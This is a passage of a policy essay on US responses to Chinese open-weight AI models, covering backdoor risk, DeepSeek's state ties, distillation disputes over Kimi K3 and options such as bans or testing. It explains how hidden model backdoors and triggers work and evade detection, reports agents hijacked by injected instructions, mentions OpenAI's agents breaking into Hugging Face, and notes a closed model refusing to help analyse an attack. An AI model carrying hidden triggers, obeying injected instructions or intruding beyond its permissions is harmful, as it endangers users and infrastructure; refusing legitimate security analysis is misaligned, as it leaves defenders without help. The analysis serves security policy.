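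Kaushik's proposal is in tension with the best part of the reply, which is that American open models are fairly harmless in Chinese hands because China has better ones. If the United States won over the swing states by releasing models that beat the Chinese ones, China's military could download them too, and the reply would fail.

A narrower version of the proposal avoids this. Lending money to deploy weights that are already public gives an adversary nothing new. A new American model would also give an adversary little if it only matched the best Chinese open model, since anyone planning harm could already use the Chinese one. This is the marginal-risk test that NTIA set out in 2024, and on Raschka's figures it leaves American developers about twelve weeks of room to improve. Within that limit, the American offer would have to win on finance, support, reliability and trust, which is where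 the DFC and the Export-Import Bank could help.

Kaushik has made no known comment on ChatBIT or the ENFORCE Act. According to TBPN Digest, he supported export controls on chips and wanted the United States to pair them with an effort to extend its lead, so he clearly knew that American technology can strengthen China. But the summary includes no limit on how capable a released model should be and no test for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

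## Chinese open-weight models as a security risk

Kaushik was also worried about models coming into the United States from China. In the June 2025 interview, as TBPN Digest summarises it, the argument ran roughly as follows:

1. DeepSeek is under Chinese state influence and has ties to China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).
2. A model can carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition.
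3. Chinese models could end up in critical infrastructure and consumer devices, where a state could trigger that behaviour months or years later.
4. The United States controls the technology it exports but has no equivalent restrictions on Chinese AI software coming in.

TBPN Digest credits Kaushik by name with the claim about military ties and the reference to backdoor research. The sentence about import restrictions is unattributed, and it describes a gap but contains no explicit proposal to fill it. Kaushik probably wanted such restrictions, but that is an inference.

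He seems to have returned to the subject a year later on NatSec Matters. A third-party summary lists cheap Chinese open models and supply chains among the episode's topics, but without a transcript, his proposals are unknown. The episode probably came out about two weeks before Kimi K3, the model that set off that summer's argument about a ban.

### DeepSeek and the Chinese state

Kaushik said someone had scrubbed the evidence of DeepSeek's PLA ties from the internet. That claim is hard to check, and the summary doesn't describe the evidence. By then, congressional investigators had found that DeepSeek's online service sent Americans' data through infrastructure connected to a company the US government designates as a Chinese military company. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer doesn't use that infrastructure.

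Three weeks after the interview, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official said the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the Chinese defence industry. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions. The records are weaker evidence of willing support than they may seem, because an army can use an open-weight model without its developer's help, as Chinese researchers did with Meta's Llama.

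A US interagency panel later approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration delayed the listing to avoid friction with Beijing. The panel evidently found the case persuasive, but its approval doesn't show what the evidence was.

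There is also some evidence against state direction. TBPN Digest's *RAND researcher on DeepSeek's real lesson, export control failures* (2025) summarises an interview that described the release of DeepSeek's weights as "almost certainly not" a coordinated state operation, since the company had already publicly committed to releasing them. But a company can publish a model for its own reasons and still have to obey its government later. The 2017 intelligence law that Kaushik had quoted to the Senate therefore supports his first premise better, since it applies to every Chinese developer, with or without military customers.

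### Backdoors

The Anthropic paper that Kaushik cited showed that a language model can behave normally until a chosen condition occurs and then act harmfully, and that standard safety training may not remove this behaviour. Others also linked this finding to DeepSeek. In testimony to the House science committee, Tim Fist warned about agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) whose behaviour might change after a certain date or inside an American organisation's network.

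Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese model contains such a backdoor. Semafor reports that the fear of hidden backdoors "has never been established with any solid evidence".

Inspecting a model's weights can't establish whether it has a backdoor, because the backdoor would be spread across the same billions of numbers as everything else the model has learned, and nobody knows how to read them reliably. Testers can instead run the model and watch for bad behaviour, but they don't know what would trigger it. If the trigger were a particular sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there would be 10^50 sequences to try. Testers can narrow the search by guessing likely triggers, such as dates or the names of government agencies. They might find a backdoor this way, but they couldn't rule one out.

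Just Security distinguishes behaviour embedded in a model from a more conventional backdoor, a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the user's computer. Such a flaw would be in the software that loads and runs the weights, and a programmer can read and replace that software.

A backdoor in a model on an isolated computer would have to be triggered by something in the model's input, such as a date in its instructions or a phrase that an attacker put on a web page, because the model could not contact Beijing for instructions. Once triggered, the model could do only what its user had permitted. A model that summarises restaurant reviews could write a bad summary, but one that writes and installs software at a power company could do serious damage. Limiting permissions therefore gives users some protection even if nobody finds the backdoor.

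### Where the models already are

Kaushik's third premise has held up well for ordinary products. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, and DoorDash routes some internal tasks through Moonshot's Kimi, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. The report gives no example of a Chinese model used in a power station's control system.

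Chinese models are hard to trace once other developers build on them. The makers of Cursor, a popular programming tool, built their Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, so a company could be using code from a Chinese-derived model without choosing one. In a report on a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China compare this problem with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to remove. They argue that models are worse in one respect, because developers can rename and adapt them until their origin is hidden. On the other hand, replacing a model doesn't require removing physical equipment.

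The committees also describe break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. Public reports said the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is a serious risk of open weights, but it differs from the one Kaushik described. The attack didn't depend on the banks having any Chinese software, and an American import restriction would not stop an attacker elsewhere from downloading the model.

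### What tests of Chinese models have found

The closest thing to evidence of a trigger is a test that the security company CrowdStrike published in November 2025. Researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 programming tasks with and without details that the Chinese Communist Party would consider politically sensitive. They ran the downloadable weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not explain the result. R1 wrote code with severe security flaws 19% of the time without such details, and 27.2% of the time when the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

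This is a relative increase of 43%, or about eight more flawed programs in every hundred. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes the largest effect as an increase of up to 50%. CrowdStrike's researchers suggested that the increase might be a side effect of training the model to follow the party's line, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned it. The 19% baseline matters more to most users than the increase, because few of them mention Tibet when asking for a program.

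The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has found weaknesses in DeepSeek's models that don't depend on politics. In its September 2025 evaluation, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. An attacker can hide such instructions in an email or web page. According to Just Security, CAISI also found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

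The hijacking result matters more to an American company, because the company itself would be the victim. A model's willingness to help criminals matters less when comparing open models, since anyone can train the refusals out. The House committees put the cost of removing them from a new model by Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, at a few thousand dollars of computing. CAISI's parent agency called that model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks, and an American developer reported in September 2026 that the model could build complete software exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Zhipu's placement on the Entity List hasn't kept its weights off American computers.

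CAISI has also found political slant, which Just Security says is getting stronger with each new Chinese model and appears in English as well as Mandarin. Running a model locally doesn't remove the slant, but a 2026 study by CTGT, a San Francisco company that makes custom models, suggests that distillation might remove it. Its researchers trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and gave both models 152 pairs of similar prompts, with one prompt in each pair about China. AI models from four American laboratories judged the answers. DeepSeek's model refused or softened answers on sensitive subjects, and the new model largely did not inherit this censorship. For example, when asked about Uyghur detention camps, DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of them, while CTGT's model described evidence that the state had held people in "internment-type facilities".

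Semafor points out that the study covers only one pair of models and doesn't explain why the censorship failed to carry over. The study also tested a model trained on DeepSeek's answers, not a cleaned version of DeepSeek's own weights. It didn't test for backdoors, so it can't rule them out.

Taken together, the tests make it possible to separate the risks of using a Chinese company's service from those of using its weights.

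| Risk | Chinese app or online interface | Weights on one's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| User data goes to China | Yes | No, unless other software sends it |
| The developer changes or withdraws the model | Yes | No |
| Political slant | Yes | Yes, though retraining may reduce it |
| Hijacking through hidden instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Insecure code | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoor | Possible | Possible |

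Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. This arrangement deals with the first two rows but not the other four.

### Kimi K3 and the argument over distillation

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. It could take in a million tokens at once, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described awe among developers and alarm in Washington. Parts of the administration already had plans for restricting Chinese models. In 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, officials had considered:

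- adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List
- issuing a security advisory that would discourage companies from using their models
- allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using the Commerce Department's supply-chain powers against Chinese open models.

Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation had stopped all four. K3 revived the effort, and by then some of those officials had left. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, objected that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors. OpenAI and Google later signed the industry letter defending access to open models, but Anthropic didn't. It said it opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted action against distillation by Chinese companies and safety tests for all sufficiently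 capable models.

Later in July the administration backed open-weight models in general but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. In the same week, American and British government testers found that K3's cyber abilities were significantly below those of other frontier models, which weakened the case for emergency action on security grounds.

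Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, only five weeks before K3, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought this was too little time for Fable to have had much effect. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* concludes that distillation from closed American models contributed to a "relatively small degree" at most. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that Claude's outputs, probably including Fable's, clearly contributed but were nowhere near the full explanation. Five weeks is too short to train a model of this size from scratch, but it could be long enough to use Fable's answers in the last stage of training.

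There is much stronger evidence that Chinese companies distil American models in general. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fudan University (2026). In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and described distillation as the core of their development strategy.

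"Core" may be too strong. Toner (2026) told the Senate that the evidence of distillation was strong but that distillation was far from the only factor in Chinese progress. War on the Rocks (2026) attributes DeepSeek R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. The quantities are also modest. The three agencies counted "billions of tokens" across six companies, while Moonshot trained its 2025 model, Kimi K2, on about 15.5 trillion.

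A small amount of data can still have a large effect, because the last stages of training use far fewer examples and depend much more on their quality. CNAS (2026) argues that the gains also compound, because a model that starts with better examples can solve harder problems and then learn from them. Distillation therefore probably saves Chinese developers time and money, but they could probably build good models without it.

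American companies have few legal remedies against distillation. The Institute for Law & AI thinks trade-secret claims are very unlikely to succeed under current law. Technical defences look more promising. In October, Anthropic said new safeguards had cut by 90 to 99 percent the amount of reasoning text others could extract from Claude (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The company admitted the safeguards might also disrupt some legitimate users.

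The threatened sanctions had not been imposed by 20 November, when Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder plan to make companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites. The disclosure might embarrass some of them into stopping. It was unclear whether the plan had much support. As of early December 2026, the United States still had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models.

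### A ban, procurement limits or tests for everyone

The best argument for a ban is that the government does not have to find a backdoor first. In June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited Kaspersky's antivirus software because the company was under Russian jurisdiction and its product had privileged access to users' computers. A January 2025 rule covers connected cars from any company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. When Kaushik spoke, the United States had no such rule for Chinese AI models, but officials could use the same powers to stop American firms from hosting them.

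A ban on hosting could work fairly well for the largest models but miss small ones, which fit on a laptop where nobody would know they were there. K3 needs a data centre, and American cloud companies are easy to regulate. Moonshot itself uses hosting as a point of control. Its licence requires a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially (Willison, 2026).

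It would also be expensive for users. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut its AI spending nearly in half while running models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. It would make some security work harder, too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an American closed model refused to help analyse the attack because the request looked like hacking. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead, as Just Security recounts.

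Procurement limits apply only to what the government and its suppliers use. Supporters of the No Adversarial AI Act, a 2025 bill, wanted a "clear firewall" between such systems and federal data, according to FDD (2025). Two proposals from 2026 go further. The China FIREWALL Act would also bar agencies from buying software built on restricted Chinese models, and section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would extend the Pentagon's prohibition to models substantially derived from them, including by distillation. Neither had become law by mid-October.

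These limits apply where a backdoor would do the most damage, and they would not restrict Airbnb. The supply chain is again the weakness, because a contractor may not know which model helped write a library it downloaded, and no test can reliably show whether one model was trained on another's answers. A rule that covers only federal purchases would also miss many private operators of critical infrastructure.

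The third option is to test all capable models, whatever their origin. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes making access to the American market conditional on tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. This would treat American and Chinese models with dangerous abilities the same way, and companies could rely on evidence instead of suspicion. The K3 evaluation showed that governments can test a new open model and publish the results quickly. But when CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months, as a former State Department official recalls in Just Security.

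That official's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also proposes tests, but as a basis for restricting particular Chinese developers and uses. The tests would cover ideological alignment and backdoors. Testing is good at finding weak safeguards and dangerous abilities, but it can miss a backdoor when the testers don't know its trigger. A pass would therefore be least informative about backdoors, the risk that worried Kaushik most.

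Kaushik's premises fit a restriction based on country of origin better than a testing regime. His mention of consumer devices also suggests a measure broader than procurement limits, which wouldn't cover those devices. But the summary doesn't specify a legal mechanism or whether he would allow Chinese weights on American servers. He has made no known public comment on K3, the proposed ban or distillation.
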